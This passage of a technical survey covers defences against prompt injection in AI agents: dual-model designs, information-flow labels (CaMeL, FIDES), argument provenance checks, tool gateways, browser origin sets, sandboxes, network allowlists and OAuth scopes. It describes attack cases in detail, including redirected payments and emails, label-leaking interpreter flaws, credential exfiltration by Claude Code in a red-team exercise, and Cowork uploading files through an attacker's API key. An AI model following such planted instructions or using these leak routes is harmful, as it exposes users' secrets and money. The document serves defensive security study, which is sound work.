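Later work agrees, with one useful exception. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks by an agent that tried to extract secrets from models and learned from their replies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, keeping a known secret out of a reply is simpler than deciding whether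 a user wanted a particular payment, as an agent's permission system must.

A model's score can also change when the benchmark does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% with 15 attempts. In the later Fable 5.1 card, Opus 5's rate was 4.8% on an updated version of the benchmark, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and included answers from fallback models. In a different set of 110 browser scenarios, attackers breached seven without added safeguards and none with them.

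### When a resistant model is enough

For some uses, this is probably good enough. With the browser safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and a real attacker would usually know less about the target and risk detection with every try. If an assistant only proposes meeting times or drafts replies for its owner to send, an occasional mistake does little damage. Strict rules would do that owner more harm by blocking work than they would prevent. Model choice also matters, and OpenClaw advises using the strongest current model for any agent that has tools or reads untrusted text.

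The case is much weaker when a single mistake can do serious harm. A sender list gives the same result on every attempt, whereas an attacker facing a model that resists 99.9% of attacks has a reason to keep trying. The stranger in the running example can post new issues for free. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's authorisation, and that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive operations. Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier's judgement that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Models have improved a lot since then, but the results with adaptive attackers give little reason to withdraw that judgement.

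Injection tests also cover only part of authorisation, because they count how often a model obeys a planted instruction. A model that never did so could still give one approved colleague another's private file, even though neither has injected anything. The stranger can also cause a leak without giving an instruction. The fault report could state, truthfully, that the fault depends on values in the private settings file. An assistant told to "deal with the open issues" might then open the file and quote those values in its public reply, and a detector for injected commands would find none.

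## Can untrusted text be tracked until it reaches an action?

When the assistant posts its public reply, ordinary code could keep the private settings out of it if that code has a record that the settings came from a private file and that a stranger's words led the assistant to open that file. Computer scientists have studied this kind of record-keeping since the 1970s under the name information-flow control. Every piece of data carries labels, and anything computed from the data inherits them.

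Untrusted text is difficult to track through an agent because most of the agent's data passes through a language model. Once the model has read untrusted text, anything it writes afterwards may depend on that text. The most thorough designs therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. An ordinary software controller stores the quarantined model's output under a variable name and shows the privileged model only that name.

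If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and displays it to the user when the privileged model instructs it to. If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox, that instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything. Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's output only when that output is a choice from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that it is on the list.

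Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also had a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind described two years later. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then email the document to the attacker, even though every step of its plan is correct.

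### How CaMeL checks each value

Google DeepMind's answer was CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. For Bob's document, a simplified plan might look like this:

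```python
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It gives every value two marks, one for the sources the value came from and one for the people who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The value `address` inherits the marks of `notes` because the quarantined model derived it from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that checks the tool, its arguments and their marks, and allows or denies the call.

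A policy for `send_email` could require that the address come from a trusted source and that its owner be allowed to read the attached document. The attacker's address fails the first test if the notes count as untrusted, and the second if the attacker isn't allowed to read the document. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, notes that the system can ask the user about an unknown address instead of refusing outright.

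The attacker can't add a step to the plan either. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter follows, but it can't create a new one (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

Because the whole plan is written as code before any of it runs, other software can inspect it first. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a diagram of possible states and checks it against rules that cover the entire run. In one example, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection, possibly after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects the missing approval before the first tool call and has the model repair the plan.

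CaMeL's interpreter has flaws of its own that can make it lose labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines a program that tries to reveal whether a bank balance is above a threshold. CaMeL blocks an email that depends directly on the balance. But the program can instead use a variable that starts as true and changes to false only when the balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips that change and never marks the variable as secret, so an email that depends on the variable goes out. The paper also reports that inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text could make it count as trusted. An attacker doesn't write the plan, so these flaws can probably be exploited only if the privileged model writes a plan with the right structure.

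### The rules for reading and writing

CaMeL's marks correspond to the two standard kinds of label. An integrity label records how far a piece of data may be trusted to influence actions, and a secrecy label records who may learn it. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* states the rules for a system in which the agent and every resource carry sets of secrecy tags (S) and integrity tags (I):

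- The agent may read a resource if S(resource) ⊆ S(agent) and I(resource) ⊇ I(agent).
- The agent may write to a resource if S(resource) ⊇ S(agent) and I(resource) ⊆ I(agent).

An agent may read a secret only if it already carries the matching secrecy tag, and it may write only to places that also carry that tag. For integrity, the agent may read only material that meets its minimum level of trust, and it may write only to places that require no more trust than that minimum. GitHub bases the material's level of trust on the author's standing in the project.

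In the running example, an assistant with the private repository's secrecy tag could read the settings file but could never comment in the public thread, which has no secrecy tags. That would stop the leak but also block every harmless comment. The owner would have to run separate assistants for the private repository and the public thread.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the labels follow the data instead. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, start each conversation as trusted and public and update its labels as new material comes in. If z is derived from x and y, then

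writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The list of writers is the record of influences that *Conflux* needs, and the list of readers would let the chief financial officer's agent check whether everyone in a channel may see the salaries. In practice, FIDES simplifies the list of writers to two values, trusted and untrusted.

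It then applies two policies. The first allows a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted. The second allows data to go to a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires the first policy for consequential actions, but lets a tool send data out if either policy is satisfied. An owner can therefore deliberately publish a private file, but a stranger's text can't cause the agent to publish it.

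These policies would keep the settings file from being posted publicly. To deal with the open issues, the assistant has to read the stranger's report, which makes the conversation untrusted. Opening the settings file then limits the conversation's permitted readers to the owner and the teammate. A public comment would fail the first policy because a stranger influenced it, and the second because the public may not read the file. Both policies would block the comment whether the stranger demanded the file or truthfully described a fault.

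The two policies also resemble the tables of pairs that were enough for the running example. The first policy connects who influenced an action with what the agent may do, and the second connects a resource with the venues where it may appear. The labels record provenance and resource scope separately, but each check must combine one of them with the venue.

### How FIDES avoids marking everything as untrusted

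An agent that keeps a single trust label for its whole conversation soon becomes useless. Suppose a user asks it to read three emails and send them to a colleague on Slack. Strangers may have written the emails, so the conversation becomes untrusted once the agent reads them. The first policy then blocks the Slack message because the request to send it comes from an untrusted conversation, even though the user asked for it.

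FIDES puts the emails into variables, as in Willison's design, but hides only results that would worsen the conversation's label. The privileged model, called the planner, can pass a hidden email to Slack without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model summarise the email, then send the summary without reading that either. The planner can open the variable to read the text, but the conversation then permanently takes on the text's label.

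Sometimes the planner needs information before it can continue. For example, the user might ask for a calendar event only if one of their emails proposes a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a policy can allow the planner to act on that answer, because a single bit can't carry an instruction. A second query extracts the date and participants, which go to the calendar without the planner seeing them. An attacker could still cause a false event to appear in the calendar, but couldn't make the agent do something else.

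FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something about the secrets it has read. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would require blocking almost every public action after the agent reads a secret.

### How well these systems do on AgentDojo

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 36 injection tasks, each with an attacker's goal. The benchmark plants the attacker's text in data the agent will read, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

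Costa and colleagues obtained these results with GPT-4o. The percentages are tasks completed when no attack was present.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| One label for the conversation, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
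| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, such as Slack messages that the policies permit. With those cases included, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with checks.

FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the agent with one label, but far fewer than the undefended agent. Hiding text in variables hurts performance even without the checks, because GPT-4o often confused the variables or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

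*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports an adapted run of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). Undefended agents in the tests by Kolluri and colleagues completed between 62.5% and 72.3%, depending on the model. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. It completed 37.5% of the tasks with its policies on, and 67% and 71% with them off.

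These drawbacks may not be permanent. Kolluri and colleagues noticed that the planner in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it often violates them unnecessarily. Their agent, Prudentia, runs on top of FIDES, gives the planner the policies and the current labels, and requires it to justify opening a variable. With GPT-5 and no human help, FIDES completed 57.1% of tasks, Prudentia 72.7%, and the undefended agent 72.3%. This is the best evidence so far that a strong model can work within such policies without completing fewer tasks, at least on this benchmark.

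Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, also did well on the banking tasks. It tries out its plan in a simulated copy of the bank before acting in the real one, and it runs in a language whose label rules the researchers proved correct with a proof checker. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the tasks while enforcing its rules throughout. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

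The zeros in the attack columns should be interpreted cautiously. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This gave their system correct labels wherever an attack could appear, which nobody deploying an agent can count on. Garby and colleagues also found that 97 of the banking suite's 144 task-attack pairs need a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain. Writing the plan before reading any untrusted text normally defeats those attacks, so only the other 47 pairs test the labels.

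### From whole conversations to single arguments

In most of the blocked tasks, what the agent reads determines what it should do next. Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks as tasks of this kind, but only 5% of the workspace tasks. Hiding the text doesn't help if the planner has to read it, and reading it makes everything afterwards untrusted.

Knowing whether each value came from the right source is more useful than putting one label on the whole conversation, which is too coarse. When an agent books travel to a conference, it has to get the flight code, hotel name and conference dates from outside sources. All of these values are untrusted, but the user wants the agent to use them.

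Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, build a defence, AuthGraph, on this idea. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. Before the agent reads anything, a separate model, given only the user's request and the list of tools, specifies that flight codes must come from the flight search. The agent then reads a hotel listing that contains a fake offer with the flight code EVIL-123. It calls the right booking tool with this code, which looks like any other flight code. The checker finds only FL-456 and FL-789 in the flight search's results, so it stops the booking.

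AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40% to 1% with GPT-4o and completed 76% of tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 69% of tasks, compared with 48% for CaMeL. But AuthGraph gives weaker guarantees than CaMeL because it lets the planner read untrusted text and has to determine whether an unexpected tool call is a harmless extra step.

CaMeL's policies can inspect the sources of each argument in a tool call, although Wang and colleagues describe it as checking whole calls without tracking where the values came from. FIDES can also require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in its body. The 2026 systems add task-specific rules for each argument. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes a similar system, PACT, which assigns each argument its own role in authorisation and tracks each value's origin through intermediate steps.

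### A PDF that may write the issue but not choose the repository

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) takes the idea furthest. Its system, IntentCap, allows only one kind of source to supply each field of an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one GitHub issue in the repository `org/proj`. The PDFs may supply the spreadsheet cells and perhaps the body of the issue, but not the repository name, even if hidden text in one of them says to create the issue in `attacker/repo`.

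A list of permitted tools can't express this rule, because creating an issue is permitted and the attacker's repository looks like any other. The rule also helps when there is no attacker. If a script joins all the text from the PDFs into one string, the model might mistake a table heading for the repository's name.

IntentCap distinguishes four sources:

- the user's request, which supplies the goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals
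- workflow instructions, such as a stored procedure for extracting tables, which supply the steps
- tool descriptions, which define what can be called and with which credentials
- the running environment, including files and tool results, which supplies observed values

A language model combines these into a proposed permission, called a lease, for one specific action. Ordinary code then checks each field. The repository field must point to where `org/proj` appears in the user's request. The code rejects a lease for `attacker/repo` because that name isn't in the request. The valid lease covers a single issue and expires after use. This design doesn't depend on trusting the model that wrote the lease, because a lease can only narrow what the user authorised.

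Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on events from four existing benchmarks. It wrongly approved none of 3,746 security-sensitive events, and it covered all 3,813 ordinary actions in a separate test of usefulness. When they merged the four sources into one trusted category, the checker wrongly approved 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. When they merged only two sources at a time, it wrongly approved between 43% and 50% of the events.

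The 94% figure shows that the checker depends on keeping the sources apart, and that two broad categories wouldn't be enough. It doesn't measure how many attacks would succeed against an agent without these distinctions, because the researchers replayed recorded events through the checker and didn't run live agents under attack. Many of the events probably differ from permitted ones mainly in the source of a field, so removing the sources was bound to make the checker perform much worse. Nobody has yet tested IntentCap against attackers who adapt to it, for example by trying to make it assign text to the wrong source.

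IntentCap also shows that provenance is hard to limit separately from the other two questions. The repository's name determines where the agent acts, and IntentCap restricts which sources may supply that name. Separate lists of approved sources and approved repositories wouldn't be enough, because the PDF and `org/proj` could both be approved even though the PDF isn't allowed to determine which approved repository the agent uses.

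### What a label cannot settle

A correct label records a value's source but doesn't show whether the value is true. If the PDF contains false figures, IntentCap will let them into the spreadsheet, because the PDF is the right source for those cells. If an attacker controls an entry in the flight search itself, AuthGraph will accept its flight code, and Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. An instruction in an email can also cause the quarantined model in FIDES to return an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person.

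The labels also have to be correct and stay attached to the text. When a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, it looks like the user's own words. IntentCap doesn't allow pasted documents to be used to choose destinations or grant approvals, but the software has to recognise that the text was pasted. Labels can also disappear in summaries and stored memories, or when one agent passes text to another, as Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated with three agents that each ran CaMeL.

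The hardest case is a task that has to take its instructions from a document. Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same user request, which was to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori lets its planner declare in advance that it will trust certain data, and the planner had declared this file trustworthy. Without that option, Randori blocked the attack but could no longer complete legitimate tasks of this kind. With one of the models, its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5%.

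When a user lets a file decide whom to pay, the software can't refuse an attacker's payment because of its source without also refusing the genuine one. CaMeL places this case outside the attacks it aims to stop, and SARA and AuthGraph exclude similar ones. Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit of information-flow defences in general.

A request can even undo the separation between plan and data. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies and told it to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. The attacker's text never reached the privileged model, but it could trigger a call to any tool in the plan. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

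In Prudentia, the agent can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, which changes the text's label to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again, instead of interrupting the user ten times for approval. But if an attacker has added a task to the list, the endorsement covers that task too.

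## What does it achieve to limit where an agent can act?

Limiting where an agent can connect can stop an attack even when the user passes on the attacker's instructions in good faith. In a February 2026 security exercise described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt for Claude Code, and the employee ran it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. A sender list or an integrity label would not have caught this because the prompt came from the user, but blocking connections to unknown addresses would have stopped the agent from sending the credentials.

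A limit on venue can therefore work where provenance fails. "Venue" covers the tool an action goes through, the destination it reaches and the audience that can see it, and operators use different controls for each.

| Part of the venue | When the assistant posted the settings file | Usual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | the function for commenting on issues | a menu of tools, rules about their arguments |
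| Destination | the code-hosting site | a network allowlist, a sandbox |
| Audience | anyone who opens the thread | a recipient list, review before sending |

For the settings file, limits on the venue would only have reduced the number of other places it could go.

### A tool on the menu is not permission for every call

The simplest control is the tool menu, the list of tools the harness offers the model. An agent with no refund tool can't call one. But once the tool is on the menu, the menu can't block a large refund to an attacker while allowing a small one to a customer.

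*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined what three popular toolkits for building agents do between the model's request and the action. LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, finds the requested tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right format, and runs it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents handle payments, adds a list of permitted actions and a key with restricted rights, but it passes on the amount and the customer as the model supplied them. By default, none of the three checks the argument values against a policy before acting. Developers can add such a check or a human approval step. The audit covered specific versions of the public code and did not examine Stripe's remote server.

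An agent built on these defaults can easily become a confused deputy, since a correctly formatted account number is enough to redirect a payment. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion test, the 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised call in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and makes five checks:

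1. *Scope*: the operator's policy must include the tool.
2. *Authorisation*: restricted arguments, such as the account to pay, must have values on the operator's list.
3. *Money*: the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. *Idempotency*: where the policy requires it, the call must come with a key that identifies the request, which limits repeated payments.
5. *Default deny*: ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every check, and treats any error as a refusal.

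In one test, a model produced a call to change a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate blocked the same call at the second check because the list of allowed accounts contained only `acct_MERCHANT_001`.

ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a fixed set of attacks, which used tricks such as lookalike characters and altered tool names. These tests had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which refused amounts greater than the ceiling. That check let through a special value that programming languages use to mean "not a number", because any comparison with it is false. ScopeGate now requires the amount to be within the allowed range. In a further test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and saw the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and all failed. In a separate control test,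 ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These were small tests in which a single author tested their own program, with no real payments. Even if the 29 attempts had been independent random samples, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%. But an account is either on the list or not, so the larger risks are probably a bug in the check, like the one in the earlier version, and a wrong entry on the list.

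Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model, even indirectly, because text that corrupts the call could corrupt the policy too. This rule is practical for a shop that knows which accounts it pays, but much less so for a personal assistant that gets a different task every hour.

### Rules written for one task

An operator can make permissions specific to a task. NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* separates an agent's registration, which establishes that the agent exists, from a signed delegation record, which sets the agent's task, resources, tools and time limit. The software enforces that record at every tool call.

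*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Fei and colleagues tested. A language model proposes its rules for each task, and ordinary code controls how they may change. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments.

In one example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" describes. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting. After the agent finds that the name is `alice`, the model proposes restricting Slack messages to that recipient. One of the recent messages then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would need a rule for sending email.

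Progent treats these changes differently. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, Progent applies P′ automatically, as it does when the Slack rule shrinks to one recipient. The two proposals that add tools are expansions and need approval. The solver can't tell that Alice's request is genuine and the stranger's is not, so the approver has to.

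Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, without a large loss of completed tasks. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. A simpler defence, which used a model to choose the tools a task needed and removed the rest, blocked more legitimate work than Progent and let more attacks through. It could only allow or remove a whole tool, so it couldn't permit email to one person and forbid it to another.

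Shi and colleagues got the 1.0% in their main tests, where the approver accepted every expansion, as a careless user might. The solver's verdict therefore blocked nothing, and the result mostly reflects how well the model wrote the rules. It is still a good result, and three kinds of attack aimed at the rule-writing model raised the rate only slightly. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, and zero when a careful person reviewed each expansion. Only 6% of the changes were expansions.

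*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 review of such defences, objects that hostile tool results may lead Progent to loosen its own rules, and notes that Progent doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers. The approval step addresses the first objection only if someone pays attention to the requests, and Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts. The guarantee also doesn't cover the first policy. Progent derives that policy from a request it assumes to be honest, but compaction can put an attacker's text into that request.

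Progent's Slack rule also leaves the body of the message unrestricted. A similar rule for the assistant in the running example could limit its comments to one public thread and still let it post the contents of the settings file there.

### Sites an agent may read and sites it may use

Shi and colleagues leave out agents that click on a screen, because a click has no recipient or amount for a rule to check. Rules for browsers can instead use the origin, the combination of protocol, host and port that identifies where a page comes from. The long-standing same-origin policy stops a script on one origin from reading pages on another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) points out that an agent can carry data across that boundary, because what it reads on one page can stay in its history after it moves to the next.

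*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a Google design called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function chooses the relevant origins and divides them into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. If a user wants a recipe's ingredients added to a shopping cart, the recipe site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. Chrome withholds content of all other origins from the agent, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page. The gating function doesn't see web content, so a page can't directly cause it to add a site.

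The origin sets reduce the number of routes by which an agent could carry data between sites. Suppose a user is signed in to 20 sites, and a task requires the agent to read three of them and act on two others. An unrestricted agent could carry data from any of the 20 sites to any of the other 19, which makes 380 routes. With the origin sets, each of the two writable sites can receive data only from the other four sites in the task, which leaves eight routes.

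The design doesn't distinguish between those eight. If the agent needs the user's address book for one step and a public forum for another, it could post the addresses in the forum. The number of such combinations is again a product, this time the number of sites the agent can read multiplied by the number it can write to. Text on one permitted site can also influence what the agent does on another. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies cases in which such text leads the agent to grant access the user never asked for.

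Chrome's first version was weaker than the full design because it tracked only the read-writable set. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) again described limiting the agent to sites relevant to the task, but did not mention a separate read-only set.

An agent sends out information even when it only reads a page, because the website receives the address that the agent requests. An attacker who gets an agent to put a private document's title in that address can read the title in the site's logs. Parker reports that Chrome therefore restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a similar check for ChatGPT. A web crawler with no access to users' conversations builds an index of public addresses, and the agent may automatically load only an address that exactly matches one in the index.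 An address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data. A list of reputable sites would offer weaker protection, since a reputable site can redirect a visitor elsewhere. The check covers leaks through the address and doesn't make the page trustworthy.

### Why a coding sandbox needs two walls

The same problem is wider for coding agents, because one command can start other programs that contact the network themselves. A sandbox can restrict all of them. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to limit shell commands and every process they start. By default, commands can read most of the computer but can write only in the project folder and a few other places, and they cannot contact any outside domain until someone allows it. The sandbox is optional. Anthropic reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84%. When OpenAI's Codex runs on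 a user's own machine, its default sandbox also blocks network access.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the file and network limits depend on each other. If the network is open, a misled agent can read the keys that log the user in to other computers and send them out over the network. If the network is closed but the agent can write anywhere, it can edit a startup file or Claude Code's own settings, and a later program may then run with wider access and open the network. The sandbox therefore blocks changes to such files, even inside the project folder. An operator who turns the file limits off keeps the list of permitted domains but loses that protection.

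Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, doesn't cover every tool. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so the sandbox's list of domains doesn't limit the web-fetching tool.

### Why a permitted domain is not a permitted recipient

A network allowlist usually contains domain names, but a domain name often doesn't identify who will receive the data. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, reviews some popular entries. Anyone can publish a package on npm, a repository on GitHub or a form on Google Docs. An entry such as `*.amazonaws.com`, which an operator may add to reach one company's storage, also matches storage that an attacker rents from Amazon.

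These are ordinary choices. The preset list of allowed domains in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which covers Codex tasks that run in the cloud, includes `github.com`, `google.com`, `npmjs.com` and `azure.com` because builds often need them. OpenAI keeps internet access off by default while the agent works, and users who turn it on can limit it to request types normally used for reading. That limit blocks ordinary uploads, but PromptArmor notes that a Google Forms link can carry answers in its address, so a read request can still send data.

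An agent that can reach only permitted domains can still send files to the wrong person through one of them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (an isolated computer simulated in software) that blocks almost all outside traffic. The machine must allow `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork needs Anthropic's service to work. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a demonstration in which a user gave Cowork a folder and a document from elsewhere. The document contained instructions and a key to someone else's Anthropic account, and Cowork used the key to upload one of the user's files to that account. The user had granted access to the folder and Anthropic had allowed the domain, but nobody had approved the account.

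The network filter worked as intended, since it checked the domain and the domain was on the allowed list. Anthropic concluded that listing a domain is better understood as "a capability grant", because it opens every function available there. It fixed the problem by adding a second filter inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued for that session. This filter has to be inside the machine because a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's when it reaches the service.

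Few operators could copy this fix for GitHub or Google. They would need to inspect encrypted traffic, which Claude Code's sandbox doesn't do by default, and recognise which credentials belong to their own accounts. PromptArmor suggests the more modest step of allowing one exact address instead of a wildcard. That works for a company's own storage but not for a shared address such as `github.com`.

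### Who can read the result

Limiting the audience is simplest when the recipient is an argument in the tool call. ScopeGate's list of payout accounts and Progent's rule that Slack messages may go only to `alice` both limit recipients this way. A channel or an issue thread is harder to check because its readers can change while its name stays the same. The check must therefore look up the current readers, as the reader labels in FIDES require.

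Many products have a person check before an agent sends anything out. NVIDIA's baseline lets an agent search messages and draft replies but requires review before it sends one. Chrome's agent tries to pause before sending a message or completing a purchase. OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard checks whether information from a conversation is about to reach a third party. If so, according to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation.

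Showing a reviewer the content helps more than naming the destination, because a reviewer who sees only "post a comment in the public thread" has no reason to refuse. But the reviewer also has to recognise the content. If the assistant drafts a helpful reply about a fault and quotes three values from the private settings file, its owner will see the values but may not remember where they came from.

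## Which of the three questions do OAuth scopes answer?

A network filter controls which services an agent can contact, but each service also decides what the agent may do there. Many do this with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An OAuth scope is a string, such as `issues:write`, that is attached to an access token and names what the token's holder may do at the service. Scopes limit tools and resources, but they contain nothing about whose words led the agent to make a request.

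### One grant, step by step

When the developer in the running example connects the assistant to the code-hosting site, each party has a role in OAuth. The developer is the resource owner, and the assistant's harness is the client. The site's login service is the authorization server, and its API (the interface that programs use) is the resource server. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe the usual sequence for an agent that acts for a person. With invented scope names, it would run like this:

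1. The client sends the developer's browser to the authorization server, along with its own identifier and the scopes it wants, `repo:read` and `issues:write`.
2. The developer logs in, sees a consent screen and approves the request.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
4. The client proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token.
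5. The client attaches the token to every request it makes to the API.
6. The API checks that the token is genuine and current, that it is for this API, and that its scopes cover the request.

The token often contains readable fields, and each has a different bearing on the three questions.

| Field | Value in the example | What it limits or records |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | the developer | the person the agent acts for |
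| `client_id` | the assistant | the program making the request |
| `aud` | the site's API | venue: the service |
| `scope` | `repo:read issues:write` | venue: the operations; resource scope: the kinds of data |

In OAuth, the `aud` ("audience") field identifies the service that should accept the token, not the people who will read the result. A token used to post in a private discussion can have the same `aud` as one used to post in a public issue thread on the same site.

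The `sub` field comes closest to provenance, but the developer's name went into it when the developer gave consent, before the assistant had read anything. When the stranger's report later leads the assistant to the settings file, `repo:read` permits reading the file, `issues:write` permits posting the comment, and both requests carry the developer's name.

Like separate lists, the two scopes also let the assistant post any file it can read in any thread where it can comment.

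### What the extensions add

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published several extensions to OAuth as numbered documents called RFCs.

The resource indicators extension (RFC 8707) narrows where a token can be used by having the client name the server for which it wants the token. Without such a limit, a malicious server that receives a token could try to use it at another service.

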